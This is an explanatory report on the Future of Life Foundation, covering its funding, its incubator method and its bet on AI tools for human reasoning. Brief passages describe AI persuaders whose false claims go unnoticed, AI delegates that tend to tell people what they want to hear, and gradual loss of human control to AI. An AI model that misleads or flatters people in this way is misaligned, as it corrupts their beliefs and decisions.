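# The Future of Life Foundation: why it starts new organizations for a safe AI transition

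## What is the Future of Life Foundation, and how does it serve the Institute's aims?

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF, or the Foundation) is a small nonprofit in Campbell, California, whose main work is to start other nonprofits. Its better-known sister organization is the Future of Life Institute (FLI, or the Institute), which Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and a few colleagues founded in 2014 to reduce the risks of powerful technology. The Institute became widely known in 2023 for an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

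The two bodies have nearly the same mission. According to the Future of Life Institute's *About us* page, the Institute wants to steer transformative technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks and towards benefiting life. The Foundation's donation page, *Future of Life Foundation*, repeats this aim and says the Foundation pursues it by "developing and supporting institutions contributing to this goal". In October 2024, Aguirre described this method to the podcast host Daniel Filan as incubation. The Foundation provides a new organization's initial funding, but it also looks for leaders, designs what the organization will do and helps run its early operations.

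The donation page lists AI, nuclear technology, bioengineering, synthetic biology and nanotechnology as "transformative technologies", but the Future of Life Foundation put AI first from the start. *Researcher (General)*, a job advertisement from its early period, focuses most on the risks of transformative AI and on the governance needed to make AI beneficial. It mentions biosecurity and nuclear technology as areas the Foundation could also take up.

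### Origin, people and money

The Foundation was founded in 2022. Its tax return for that year, which the nonprofit database Siviq reproduces, shows $25,025,000 in contributions, a little interest, no spending and no employees. The money was to pay for research and operations from 2023 onward. The job advertisement comes closer than the return to explaining why this work needed a separate body. It says the Foundation would identify gaps in existing efforts, decide which new organizations should fill them, and then recruit and fund the founders.

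The first board had four directors. Tegmark was president until October 30, when Aguirre took over. The others were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Mihaela Chita-Tegmark, who is married to Tegmark. All four also sit on the Institute's board, whose only other member, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page, is Victoria Krakovna. Aguirre, a theoretical physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, is the Institute's president and chief executive. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025, which the auditor signed in June 2026, confirm that Aguirre is still on the Foundation's board. The evidence for the other three is the 2022 return, and the board may have changed since.

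The Foundation's staff is small. It had two people in October 2024, when Aguirre told Filan that it had "just recently doubled". The Institute reported 29 employees for that year in the tax return that Siviq reproduces. Aguirre also told Filan that would-be founders should write to him or to Josh Jacobson. Oly Sourbut has since appeared on the Future of Life Institute Podcast as a Foundation researcher, and a 2026 announcement describes Ben Goldhaber as a former member.

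The Foundation and the Institute are hard to separate administratively. According to the job advertisement, either one might employ the applicants. At the end of 2025 the Foundation owed the Institute $959,308, mostly or wholly for payroll and other costs that the Institute had paid on its behalf, while the Institute owed the Foundation $430,343 for consulting fees.

The Foundation's founding money came from the Institute. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile that draws on tax filings, lists a grant of $25,025,000 "to establish and fund" the Foundation. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, but the Foundation's own return reports the same sum in 2022. The money almost certainly came from a gift by Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page dates the gift to 2021 and calls Buterin its largest donor by far.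 No filing traces the money from the gift to the grant, but the Institute had few other funds. Its net assets were about $2.4 million before the gift, and ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page shows contributions of $481,825 in 2020, $670.5 million in 2021 and $21,898 in 2022.

In 2022 the Institute also gave $162.6 million to set up the Lightcone Foundation, which had the same four directors. According to its tax return, again on Siviq, Lightcone's purpose is to support the Future of Life Foundation's mission, primarily through grants. The two start-up grants made up about half of the $372.7 million that the Institute reported giving away that year. In 2025 Lightcone granted $45.2 million back to the Institute, which was 99% of the Institute's income. The Institute's finances page says that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, and Lightcone very probably holds at least some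 of it.

The Foundation's income after 2022 is harder to establish. Large sums cannot have come directly from the Institute, because the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* put its total grants to charities at $9.2 million in 2023 and $7.3 million in 2024, and the 2024 return does not list the Foundation as a recipient. Lightcone is the most likely source, though this is an inference from Lightcone's purpose.

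On paper, the Institute supports the Foundation. Grantable's *Future of Life Institute* profile, based on tax filings, gives this as the Institute's purpose, and the Institute's accounts place it under the section of the tax code for "supporting organizations", charities that avoid the stricter rules for private foundations by serving another charity. Because the two boards are so similar, this formal arrangement seems to make little difference in daily practice.

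### From a gap to fewer catastrophes

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which an organization expects its activities to lead to the result it wants. The Foundation's can be set out in six steps. These are reconstructed from the Foundation's advertisements and announcements and from Aguirre's interview, and the wording is not the Foundation's own.

1. Find a gap. Researchers look for work that the mission needs and that nobody is doing well. The advertisement suggests searching in AI governance, biosecurity, nuclear conflict, climate change, forecasting and recovery after a global catastrophe.
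2. Design an organization to fill it. The researchers test whether the idea is feasible, consult experts, estimate the likely impact and look for ways in which the new body could do harm.
3. Find founders. Candidates have to show that they can bring the organization to life, and they develop the Foundation's research into a proposal of their own.
4. Launch it. If the proposal convinces the Foundation, the founders get operational support and enough money to run for a substantial period.
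5. See its work adopted. Governments, companies, researchers or the public have to use what the organization makes, or act on what it finds.
6. Fewer catastrophic mistakes follow, because people with power over dangerous technology now decide better or face better rules.

The Foundation has described the first four links in some detail, and they are largely under its control. It has written much less about the last two. *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, its 2025 call for fellows, says that such work "could be decisive in averting existential risk", which asserts the sixth link without showing how the fifth would come about. *Lab leaks black holes and eggs epistemic case study*, which announces a 2026 competition for AI-assisted methods of investigating disputed questions, partly addresses the fifth. The Foundation expects organizations like itself to be early adopters, and hopes that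 the resulting tools will inform its own strategy and so "move millions of dollars per year". That would be a limited form of adoption, by a friendly funder, and far short of adoption by a ministry or an AI company.

The length of the chain matters because each link depends on the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that each link holds with probability 0.8 if the previous one has held. All six then hold with probability 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. Starting many organizations gives more chances of success, and the Foundation tentatively planned to start three to five a year. But the extra chances help only where the failures are independent. If decision-makers don't want this kind of work at all, every organization will fail at the fifth link.

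### What the Institute wants, and what the Foundation adds

According to its *Past volunteers* page, the Future of Life Institute opposes AI that poses large-scale risks to humanity, "including via power concentration", and favors AI "built to solve real human problems". It considers the current development of frontier AI, the most capable systems available, unsafe and unaccountable.

Aguirre told Filan that the Institute wants mandatory licensing for frontier systems, with an independent third party carrying out or checking the safety evaluations before release. The requirements would rise with a system's power and fall to roughly zero for very lightweight or very narrow systems. The Institute also wants to pause the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of abilities of a human mind, until there is a much better system for managing the risks.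 It wants nobody to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, without something close to a proof of safety. Aguirre doubts that such a proof is possible even in principle, and compares the problem to ten kindergartners who bring in a corporate CEO to solve their problems and then expect to control the CEO.

Aguirre worries that power could become concentrated in three ways. A handful of AI companies could dominate the economy, or a government could use AI to surveil people and suppress dissent. Power could also pass to AI itself without a dramatic takeover, as people hand more and more decisions to a network of AI systems until human agency is largely gone.

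The projects on the Future of Life Institute's *Our work* page fit these aims. One is *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre's essay on why and how to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence. In the *Acknowledgements*, Aguirre describes the essay as his own opinion, compatible with the Institute's official position but distinct from it.

The Institute pursues its aims through campaigns, policy work and grants. It took part in developing the EU's AI Act, testified in the US Congress and sent the Trump administration recommendations for its AI Action Plan. It also pays online creators to cover AI. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million on grants to charities and $5.8 million on marketing and communications, about three times as much as the year before.

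These means all depend on people who are already there, such as a legislator to persuade, an audience to reach, or an applicant with a plan. The Foundation is for cases where the people needed are missing. For example, the Institute's licensing proposal needs independent evaluators who are competent to judge frontier systems. If too few exist, more advocacy will not produce them, but an incubator might. This example is hypothetical, but the Foundation's first launch, a technical AI policy group called CARMA, is a similar case. Its other early project, the biodiversity group Wise Ancestors, which it took over from the Institute, has much less to do with the Institute's aims for AI.

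The forecasting site Metaculus is a mixed precedent for an organization meant to serve the Institute from outside. Aguirre started it at the same time as the Institute, partly so that people trying to steer the future would know more about what was coming. Asked how useful it had been to the Institute, Aguirre answered "surprisingly little". Whether an event was 70% or 80% likely hardly ever changed a decision. The valuable part was turning a vague concern into a precise question. Aguirre made some exceptions, including forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which people in AI safety take seriously. Still, the case shows that a well-made tool for better thinking can stall at the fifth link even when its maker is also its intended user.

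### Does building AI tools fit with calling for a pause?

Since 2025 the Foundation's most visible program has been "AI for human reasoning", which focuses on AI tools that help people understand their situation, decide well and cooperate. This seems at odds with the Institute's campaign. The Institute wants to stop the race to build AGI, and it refuses donations from AI companies, naming Anthropic among them. But in its competition, the Foundation cites the memory features of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as a partial example of what it hopes to see more of.

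The usual way to reconcile the two is to distinguish tools from replacements. A tool might gather the evidence on a disputed question and show which claims rest on which sources, leaving a person to decide what to believe. An autonomous replacement takes over the goal and makes the decisions itself. The Institute's strictest demands concern systems that could replace people in general, and its stated preference for AI that solves human problems is compatible with building tools. The Foundation's fellowship call is too, since it seeks a future that "robustly empowers humans". A pause in developing AGI also would not withdraw existing models, so one can consistently want development to stop and want people to use those models well.

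The tools might even help bring about a pause. Aguirre wants the pause to last until better risk management is in place, and both require rivals to agree. He recalls when the heads of the leading labs could sit in one room, smiling and agreeing with each other, and says that some of them are now bitter rivals. If AI can make it easier for such rivals to find terms and trust them, the Foundation is working on a precondition of what the Institute asks for. This argument is reasonable but so far speculative.

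The distinction between tools and replacements leaves some tension, because it sorts AI by how people use it, while a pause or a license applies to the underlying model. The same general-purpose model can power a fact-checking aid in one product and an autonomous agent in another. Such a model is neither lightweight nor narrow, so a reasoning tool built on it would depend on the kind of system the Institute wants to restrain and would not qualify for the exemption that Aguirre described.

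The competition's judging questions have a similar effect. One of them, "Does it scale with improvements to AI or more compute?", favors designs that gain from frontier progress, and people who build such designs acquire some interest in that progress continuing. The question can also be read as ordinary prudence, since models are improving whether or not the Institute approves, and a method that next year's models make obsolete is a poor investment. More computing power could also improve results without any new model. By October 2026 the Foundation had awarded more than $200,000.

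The more serious difficulty, to my mind a practical one, would be over-reliance.

Aguirre's third worry about power was that people would hand over their decisions bit by bit, and a tool that reasons well makes that tempting. The Institute's podcast episode with Sourbut has a chapter on human use and atrophy, so the Foundation's researchers are aware of the problem. Users are still deciding if they check the sources behind an AI-built analysis, but once they stop checking, the same software has in effect replaced them.

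## Why start organizations instead of funding existing ones, and how are ideas and founders chosen?

The Future of Life Foundation works through the first four links of its theory of change, from finding a gap to launching an organization. Its early advertisement for a researcher gave a tentative plan to launch an average of three to five organizations a year for five years, or 15 to 25 in total. This was ambitious for a body that still had only two employees in October 2024. For comparison, *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026), Coefficient Giving's interview with Ambitious Impact (AIM) chief executive Samantha Kagel, reports that the charity incubator has helped launch a little over 50 nonprofits since 2018. AIM also picks its ideas before its founders, and it has its own research team and a two-month training program. It has averaged six or seven launches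 a year, so the Foundation was aiming for roughly half AIM's rate or more.

### From an idea to an organization

The Foundation had a preliminary list of ideas when it advertised for its researcher. It liked them but thought they needed much more investigation, and it wanted new ones too. The researcher would help decide which ideas to pursue, then assess proposals from people who wanted to lead them. Someone who has spent months on an idea can tell a shallow proposal from a good one, but also has a reason to want the idea to go ahead.

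Work on an idea can stop before an organization is founded. Another advertisement on a job site, posted under the name Future of Life Organizations and apparently for the same kind of work, lists results that a staff member might be responsible for. One is a conclusion that progress in an area is not feasible at present, with the reasons. Others are a product specification, or a sketch of an organization with a plan for recruiting and funding its team. At most, the staff member also finds a founder and carries out the plan.

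The Future of Life Foundation has advertised a full-time post, *Founder Search and Recruitment Lead*, to search for founders.

The operational help that Aguirre mentioned to Filan is mostly paperwork. In its job listing *Nonprofit Operations Manager & 501(c)(4) Specialist*, the Future of Life Foundation sought someone to spend half their time on Future of Life Action and Research (FLARE), a new advocacy nonprofit. The tasks included finishing the legal set-up with lawyers and arranging bank accounts and accounting. Founders who don't have to do this themselves can start their main work sooner.

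### Why not just make grants?

The Foundation has published almost nothing about why starting an organization would be better than funding an existing one. Its advertisements describe the plan without giving reasons for it, and Aguirre explained to Filan what incubation involves but not when it is better than a grant. Aguirre came closest to giving a reason when he described how the Institute chooses its grants. The Institute looks for work that won't happen by itself, such as research on the concentration of power, which few people study even though many worry about it. It also funds work that would probably happen anyway but too late, such as projects in the security and governance of computing power. These are both good reasons to fund the work, but they don't settle whether the money should go to an existing group or a new one.

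The argument for founding can be reconstructed from the method, though the Foundation has not put it in these words. Some important work goes undone. Offering grants will not change that, because the people who could do the work have not come together or settled on a plan. The Foundation can supply the plan and find the people, so its money achieves more this way than it would in the budget of an existing group. This holds only under three conditions:

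1. No existing organization does the work or could readily take it on.
2. Founders and workable designs are scarcer than money.
3. The funder knows enough to design the organization and to recognize a good leader for it.

The second half of condition 1 matters because an established group with good staff might soon take up neglected work if a donor offered to pay. Kagel told Coefficient Giving that this often goes badly because a project inside a large organization has to fit existing systems and values, go through a chain of command and compete with other departments for resources. Kagel argued that a small organization with one aim can take more risks and correct its mistakes faster. It also draws attention, money and talent to a neglected area, whereas a small part of a larger project might go unnoticed. But Kagel makes an exception for projects that need a lot of capital at the start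 or depend on influencing people who are hard to reach. This exception matters for the Foundation because much of the work in its field is influencing ministers and the heads of AI companies.

One way to compare the two options is by their counterfactual impact, which is how much more likely the work is to get done with the money than without it. Let *p* be the chance that the money gets the work done, and *q* the chance that somebody would have done it anyway. If the two are independent, the counterfactual impact is *p* × (1 − *q*).

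Suppose that the governments of small countries want independent tests of the AI systems they plan to buy. A university laboratory already runs such tests for two governments and could serve ten with another $1 million. Suppose also that a grant to the laboratory would work with probability 0.8, and a new organization with probability 0.3 because it would have to hire testers and win officials' trust from scratch. The laboratory has an even chance of finding the money elsewhere, so *q* is 0.5. The grant then scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the new organization 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The new organization might also hire away the laboratory's testers.

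Now suppose that AI companies would report dangerous near misses in confidence to a neutral body, but that none exists. The companies distrust the campaign groups that might apply for a grant, and the consultancies that might apply depend on the companies for income. A grant to any of these has perhaps a 0.1 chance of working. A new body with a suitable charter and a founder who has run incident reporting in aviation might have a 0.3 chance. If *q* is 0.1, the grant scores 0.09 and the new body 0.27. Founding would still be the better choice if it took twice the resources, which it might, because it uses the time of the funder's staff and of founders who could be doing something else. When AIM estimates the impact of its charities, it counts what the founders could otherwise have done against that impact.

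These figures are all invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Within each case, *q* is the same for both options, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. How neglected a problem is helps to decide whether to spend money on it at all. The choice between founding and funding depends on *p*, and so largely on whether a suitable host already exists. The Foundation's method begins with a search for gaps, which isn't enough by itself to make that choice.

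The near-miss example also shows how condition 3 can fail. AI companies know the Institute for its campaign to pause their work, so they could well doubt the neutrality of a body designed by the Institute's sister organization.

### How selection opened up

In 2024, Aguirre told Filan that the Foundation had no public list of ideas for new organizations, and that a conversation with a would-be founder would show whether there was "an interesting match". This suited the Foundation's approach of choosing an idea and then looking for someone to lead it. That approach tests whether a person can adopt someone else's idea and turn it into a convincing plan, but it gives less evidence of how the person works.

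AIM starts from the same approach but adds an eight-week program that pairs candidates with various ideas and co-founders to see which combinations work. Conflict between co-founders is a common cause of failure, so AIM tries to bring it out early and watches how people resolve it. Even then, about a quarter of the organizations depart from AIM's initial guidance, for example by adopting a different theory of change.

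The Future of Life Foundation described its 2025 fellowship as "somewhere between a research fellowship and a startup incubator". It ran for 12 weeks, from July 14 to October 3, and paid each fellow $25,000 to $50,000, with $5,000 for computing costs and a place in a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. Applicants needed no particular background and could bring their own ideas, as long as these concerned AI tools for coordination or for epistemics, meaning how well people form accurate beliefs. The Foundation's listing, *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, invited professionals, entrepreneurs and people early in their careers, from anywhere in the world. The Foundation selected fellows through a screening and an interview, and wanted people with a "doer" mentality.

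The fellows were to scope a project, build a roadmap and a prototype, and present the result to potential funders, including the Foundation. In some cases the Foundation hoped to support them afterwards or help them launch an organization. Over twelve weeks, it could learn much more than from a written proposal about whether someone can pick a tractable problem, build something that works and change course on good advice. It could learn less about whether the person can hire and manage staff or keep an organization funded for years. The Foundation also paid for every project in advance, including any that led nowhere. According to a reply in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, several of the fellows' projects have continued, some with the Foundation's support, but it was uncertain whether there would be more fellowships.

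In its 2026 competition for AI-assisted methods of investigating disputed questions, the Foundation paid for completed work instead of funding it in advance. Only the winners received money, from $5,000 to $50,000 each. Four weeks before the deadline, entrants could submit a plan or a partial version and hear whether it seemed on track for a prize. FLF preferred a few large prizes to many small ones, and said that strong entries might lead to an offer of further funded work. It put the chance of such an offer at 75% for an entry that won the top prize of $50,000, though paid work with the Foundation falls short of founding an organization.

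The *Judging Criteria* for the competition concern the work almost exclusively. An entry should help a thoughtful person reason better about a case, and do so meaningfully better than an off-the-shelf research tool or a careful investigation with Claude Code. The other criteria ask:

- whether the method carries over to different kinds of question
- whether other teams can build on its output
- whether it improves with better models or more computing power
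- whether the entrant explains it clearly enough for others to replicate
- whether it holds up against sources that try to mislead it
- whether it changes how the judges think about the problem.

A real but mild improvement on existing methods could earn up to $15,000, a notable one up to $35,000, and a substantial advance up to $50,000. Judges were to try each tool on a question they were curious about, and usually to rank a rough prototype with a clear method above a polished one with an opaque method.

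The competition tests a proposed method rigorously but is a poor test of whether the entrant would make a good founder. Kagel says that AIM cares more about personality than credentials, and looks for grit, a "dogged focus on impact" and the ability to work with a co-founder. Judges can't see these traits in an entry of about ten pages, and the best entry may come from somebody who doesn't want to run an organization. The competition also favors people who can afford to work for weeks without pay. However, it reaches people whom headhunters wouldn't have known to call, and it costs the Foundation little per person.

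The newer routes depend less on the Foundation's foresight, because outsiders supply the ideas and, in the competition, prove them before they receive any money. This makes condition 3 easier to meet, but it also makes the Foundation more like an ordinary grantmaker with an open call, which weakens its claim to do something that grants cannot.

### Can people incubate work they have never done?

Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, an online forum about AI risk and human reasoning, has advised perhaps two dozen people against starting an incubator. In a conversation published by Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund, Habryka explained that most of them wanted to incubate in a field where they had never produced valuable work themselves. Habryka gave the example of "the FLI fellowship", saying it was trying to get people to do interesting work on AI for epistemics although its organizers had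 done none. Habryka very probably meant the Foundation's 2025 fellowship, since the subject fits. Chen warns that an AI edited the transcript and sometimes distorted the meaning.

Habryka's model is Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley start-up incubator, which Habryka thinks succeeded mainly because people who had founded companies ran it. Habryka therefore argues that anyone who wants to incubate a type of organization should first build one. Habryka considers funding a little less risky because a funder affects an organization's culture less, does not tell people how to run things, and can take advice from others on an ultimately yes-or-no decision.

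The objection is strongest against the Foundation's original method, in which its own staff design the organization. Its advertisement for a researcher listed experience of founding organizations only among the "additional possible qualifications", along with a record of successful grantmaking. The objection applies less to Aguirre, who co-founded the Institute and started the forecasting site Metaculus, which is a tool for epistemics. But Metaculus was built around human forecasters, and experience with it only partly carries over to tools built on language models. The objection applies least to the competition, where the Foundation mostly judges finished work and doesn't tell anyone how to run an organization.

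Habryka also worries that an incubator that keeps producing organizations will eventually produce some that make the world worse, and that their founders will then have a strong incentive to discourage open discussion of the harm. The Foundation's selection rules hardly address this. The Foundation asked its researcher to look for the downside risks of ideas, but its published criteria for people and entries barely cover a founder's judgment of harm, which a "doer" mentality can't replace.

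Chen is more favorable to incubators and runs one, Surplus, which was about to launch when the two spoke. It looks for founders in several areas, including AI for epistemics and coordination. Chen argues that when money is plentiful, the scarce things are "orgs, projects, people, and good ideas". In the discussion below the transcript, Chen adds that the field should worry less about improving its funding decisions and more about making opportunities happen at all. If Chen is right, condition 2 holds. Chen admits to having a stake in the matter, and FLF thanks Chen for contributing to its competition, so Chen is not quite an outsider.

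Chen's own case also complicates the claim, because Surplus needed one to two million dollars and Chen had raised none of it at the time of the conversation. Charities from Ambitious Impact (AIM) face a similar problem later. AIM's appeal to donors, *Fund the next generation of the world's most effective charities*, describes a "valley of death" for charities that have early results but too short a record to attract major funders. A field can have plenty of money overall and still have little available at a particular stage, so an incubator's seed funding is not enough if nobody will fund the years that follow.

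AIM's record is the best evidence against a strict version of Habryka's rule. Its charities have raised about $68 million, and about 85% of the participants in its program secure funding for their first year. It has launched groups that work on lead paint, the care of premature babies and radio dramas about family planning, and its staff are unlikely to have done valuable work in all of these fields beforehand. Between 20% and 25% of its organizations close within two years, depending on which AIM figure you use. At that rate, the Foundation would lose three to six of the 15 to 25 organizations it planned. Kagel thinks it might be better if AIM's rate were higher, because the worst outcome is an organization that has "middling impact for too long".

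Most of these figures are AIM's own. Giving What We Can writes in *AIM*, a page for donors, that outside evaluators have supported some of the charities, but that it knows of none that has directly evaluated the incubator. Even if the charities do well, that doesn't prove that starting them was better than funding existing ones, because the same founders and donors might have done well elsewhere.

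AIM's one large venture outside its specialty supports a milder version of Habryka's rule. For two years it ran Founding to Give, an incubator for for-profit start-ups whose founders pledged to give charity half of what they made from selling the company. AIM chose 38 founders from more than 3,000 applications across two cohorts, and they launched 24 companies. Several went on to leading start-up programs. AIM still ended the program, because the most promising versions of it needed different talent and connections from those AIM had. It is now looking for others to develop the idea, especially industry experts who have founded something before.

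AIM also has an advantage in measuring impact that is hard to transfer to the Foundation's field. It can count the people its charities help and estimate the years of healthy life those people gain. When the Maternal Health Initiative, one of these charities, collected its own data, it found that the research behind its idea had tracked the wrong outcomes, and it closed. An organization that builds tools for better reasoning has no comparable measure. It could have middling impact for a long time before its founders or the Foundation had good grounds to shut it down.

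## Why does the Foundation bet on AI for human reasoning?

The Foundation's case for building AI reasoning tools rests mainly on argument, because nobody can yet measure how much good they do. By "AI for human reasoning" it means uses of AI that improve people's understanding and decisions by more than they complicate the world. That rules out many uses. For example, software that lets every lawyer draft ten times as many contracts helps each lawyer, but may leave everyone with more contracts than they can read. Foundation researcher Oly Sourbut uses "human" to cover anyone from one person to all of humanity, and "reasoning" to cover everything from noticing a problem to acting on it together.

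### Five premises

The Future of Life Foundation made the argument in a few paragraphs when it announced its 2025 fellowship, and its allies have made it at greater length. It has five premises:

1. People who cause a catastrophe usually err by their own lights, because they bring about something they did not want.
2. Fast AI progress makes such errors likelier.
3. AI also makes much better tools for avoiding them possible.
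4. Too few people are building these tools.
5. The tools help whether AI takes off suddenly or gradually.

Raymond Douglas (2025), in *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, defends the first premise by arguing that basically nobody wants the world to end. If people end it anyway, they will have misunderstood their situation, failed to act together or lost control of their institutions. This argument fits an accidental war or a race that every participant regrets. But Douglas also mentions people who would knowingly accept a substantial risk from AI if it might bring medical advances in time to save their families. The argument fits them less well, because they may understand the risk fully, and a better forecast would not change their minds.

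The second premise is easier to accept. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* describes a near future in which AI systems develop weapons faster than people can study the risks, while countries quarrel over who controls AI and who benefits from it. A government that takes a year to decide can cope if its options stay the same for that year, but in this future they might not.

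The third premise can hold even if AI has no better judgment than people. FLF argues that the best human investigations are rare mainly because they take so much diligence and time, and only occasionally because they need exceptional insight. Language models are well suited to the work that takes diligence.

A reader of Douglas's essay objected that someone who heard in 1980 about both the internet and the language models of 2025 would have expected more from the internet, yet "in practice the internet was not great at this". Douglas agreed that current models will by default make things both better and worse, but saw some advantages over the internet. The average head of a leading AI company is somewhat worried about causing extinction, whereas the average head of a social media company may be content with a product that harms the world. AI may also be easier to steer because only a few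 people control it. This second advantage is doubtful, because concentrated power is one of the things the Institute fears most. Another reader remembered the early internet as surprisingly cooperative until companies began to optimize it for engagement. If that history is right, a reasoning tool's ownership and business model may matter as much as its design, which would be a reason to start nonprofits to build such tools.

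The Foundation's fifth premise, that clear heads and coordination matter under either kind of takeoff, is true, but the tools have to be in use by the time takeoff happens. Douglas concedes that the strategy fails if takeoff is really fast. At present speeds, Douglas thinks it could work, because the tools that everybody needs may require nothing better than the models of mid-2025, and the tools that need stronger models, such as those for international coordination, need only a few users.

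Douglas takes these premises further than the Foundation does, suggesting that "societal uplift" might deserve a higher priority than technical alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Societal uplift means helping society reason, coordinate and steer its institutions well enough to stop endangering itself. A society that could reliably refrain from building dangerous AI would not need to solve alignment in a hurry. When one reader doubted that any level of competence would remove the danger for good, Douglas settled for a weaker goal, a tipping point after which society keeps solving new problems as they arise. Even this might require governments strong enough to prevent misuse and citizens strong enough to control those governments, which would be hard to achieve with software.

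### Won't somebody build these tools anyway?

A dedicated effort may make some AI tools for reasoning available sooner, even though AI companies have strong reasons to sell such tools and general-purpose models may soon do much of this work unprompted. The best case for this is in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt. They concede that nobody could bring an important application forward by decades. The possible gain may be only weeks or months for the most profitable applications, but it could be many months or even years for those that are harder to imagine or sell.

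A few months could still be decisive if they change which technology arrives first. Suppose AI will make a new weapon easy to build in 18 months, and the market would supply good tools for verifying a ban in 21. Speeding up the tools by four months would make the ban enforceable before the weapon spreads. A builder can also speed up the tools alone, whereas delaying the weapon may take a consensus. Forethought suggests several ways to go faster, such as collecting examples of known decision errors to train models on, designing tests that developers will compete on, and preparing institutions to adopt a tool as soon as it works.

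The paper concludes that around 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such applications. Even if that figure is wrong, the paper's reasoning gives the Foundation a way to choose between projects. By that reasoning, tools with large public benefits and few paying customers, such as treaty verification, are better projects than a general research assistant that several companies are already competing to improve.

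### What the tools would do

The Foundation and Forethought work closely together. Forethought's *Oly Sourbut* page lists three pieces that Sourbut wrote with Forethought researchers in December 2025 and January 2026. Two are "design sketches" of tools that somebody could build soon. Together, the two groups have proposed roughly six kinds of tools.

| Kind of tool | Failure it addresses | What it might do |
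|---|---|---|
| Tracing and checking claims | People repeat claims whose basis they cannot see | Find a claim's original source and the best replies to it |
| Forecasting and scenarios | Leaders miss a danger or misjudge the effects of a plan | Estimate the chance of an event, or play out a decision |
| Negotiation and mediation | Rivals miss a deal that all of them would prefer | Test many more proposals than human negotiators could |
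| Decision support | Someone under pressure makes an avoidable mistake | Point out a misconception or a neglected option in time |
| Tests of AI honesty | People rely on AI that misleads them | Measure whether users end up with truer beliefs |
| Collective action | Many people want a change but nobody can move alone | Help them find each other and agree on joint action |

A tool can affect people who never use it. Cotton-Barratt, Vaintrob and Sourbut (*Some tools for collective epistemics*, 2026) hope that if it becomes easier to see who is trustworthy, society might settle into an equilibrium that rewards honesty. Today, a pundit who is often wrong faces few consequences. If readers' software displayed the pundit's record beside each new prediction, pundits who exaggerate would start to lose readers.

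Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a hypothetical search box that would return a probability as good as a top human forecaster's. Aguirre's experience with Metaculus is a reason to doubt how much this would help, because framing the questions helped the Institute more than the forecasts did. But Aguirre also told Filan that Metaculus gave war in Ukraine a much higher probability than most people did, and that some people apparently left the country because of the forecast.

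A simple model of decisions explains both experiences. Suppose that leaving home would do a family 10 units of harm, and staying through a war would do it 100. The family should leave if the probability of war is above 10/100, or 10%. Its decision would change if a forecast moved from 5% to 40%, but not if it moved from 70% to 80%. Forecasts are therefore most valuable when they are surprising and fall on the other side of somebody's threshold, and Aguirre says that the numbers on Metaculus are usually not that surprising. Working out which decision is at stake, and what would change it, is useful much more often, so an AI tool that only produced probabilities more easily would leave out the more useful part of Metaculus.

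Experiments on persuasion provide stronger evidence for checking claims and testing honesty. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions and had chosen the topics. Its advantage seems to come from volume. When limited to human speed and message length, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

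The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants barely noticed false claims. The share of claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up. This is a good reason to build tools that check claims as fast as AI produces them.

The finding is also a warning about reasoning assistants, which are themselves AIs that give people a lot of information quickly. In the experiments, false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. Users' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a tool works. Lizka Vaintrob has suggested a benchmark of how much better informed people are after using an AI product, which companies might take pride in doing well on. The danger from any single conversation is limited, since Hackenburg and colleagues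 found that the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. But people would use an assistant every day, and its maker could decide which positions it argues for.

### How two rivals might reach an agreement and keep it

Suppose two AI developers are racing towards a dangerous system. Each would prefer that both slow down, but neither will do so alone, and neither wants to admit how much it would give up for a deal. Vaintrob describes tools that could help.

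First, each developer tells an AI delegate what it wants and what the delegate may reveal. The delegate has to represent the developer's real interests, but current models still tend to tell people what they want to hear. The delegates then exchange far more proposals than human negotiators could, perhaps through a neutral mediator that hears both sides' secrets and passes none on. Economists have proved that no mediator can always remove the temptation to lie to it without giving up some good deals, so the aim is to keep the gain from lying small.

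The delegates return with a draft, and human leaders decide whether to sign it. The leaders need to understand the draft, have the authority to sign it, and stay within competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals.

Keeping the agreement is harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a joint slowdown is worth 3 to each developer and a race is worth 1. A developer that secretly races while the other slows down gets 4, but if the other catches it in time, the race resumes and it gets 1. If *d* is the chance of getting caught in time, cheating is worth 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*, on average. Honesty is worth at least as much when *d* is one third or more. If more powerful technology makes a secret lead worth 10, the required chance rises to 7/9, or about 78%, so verification has to be better.

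Vaintrob suggests sending in an AI inspector that the other side trusts. It would examine how a developer uses its computing power, report only whether that use breaks the agreement, and then be reset so that it forgets the rest. For this to work, the inspector must see all the relevant computers, including any in an undeclared data center, and must recognize falsified records. Both sides also need proof that it has forgotten. Even then, a third developer that never signed the agreement could keep racing and make the slowdown worthless to the other two.

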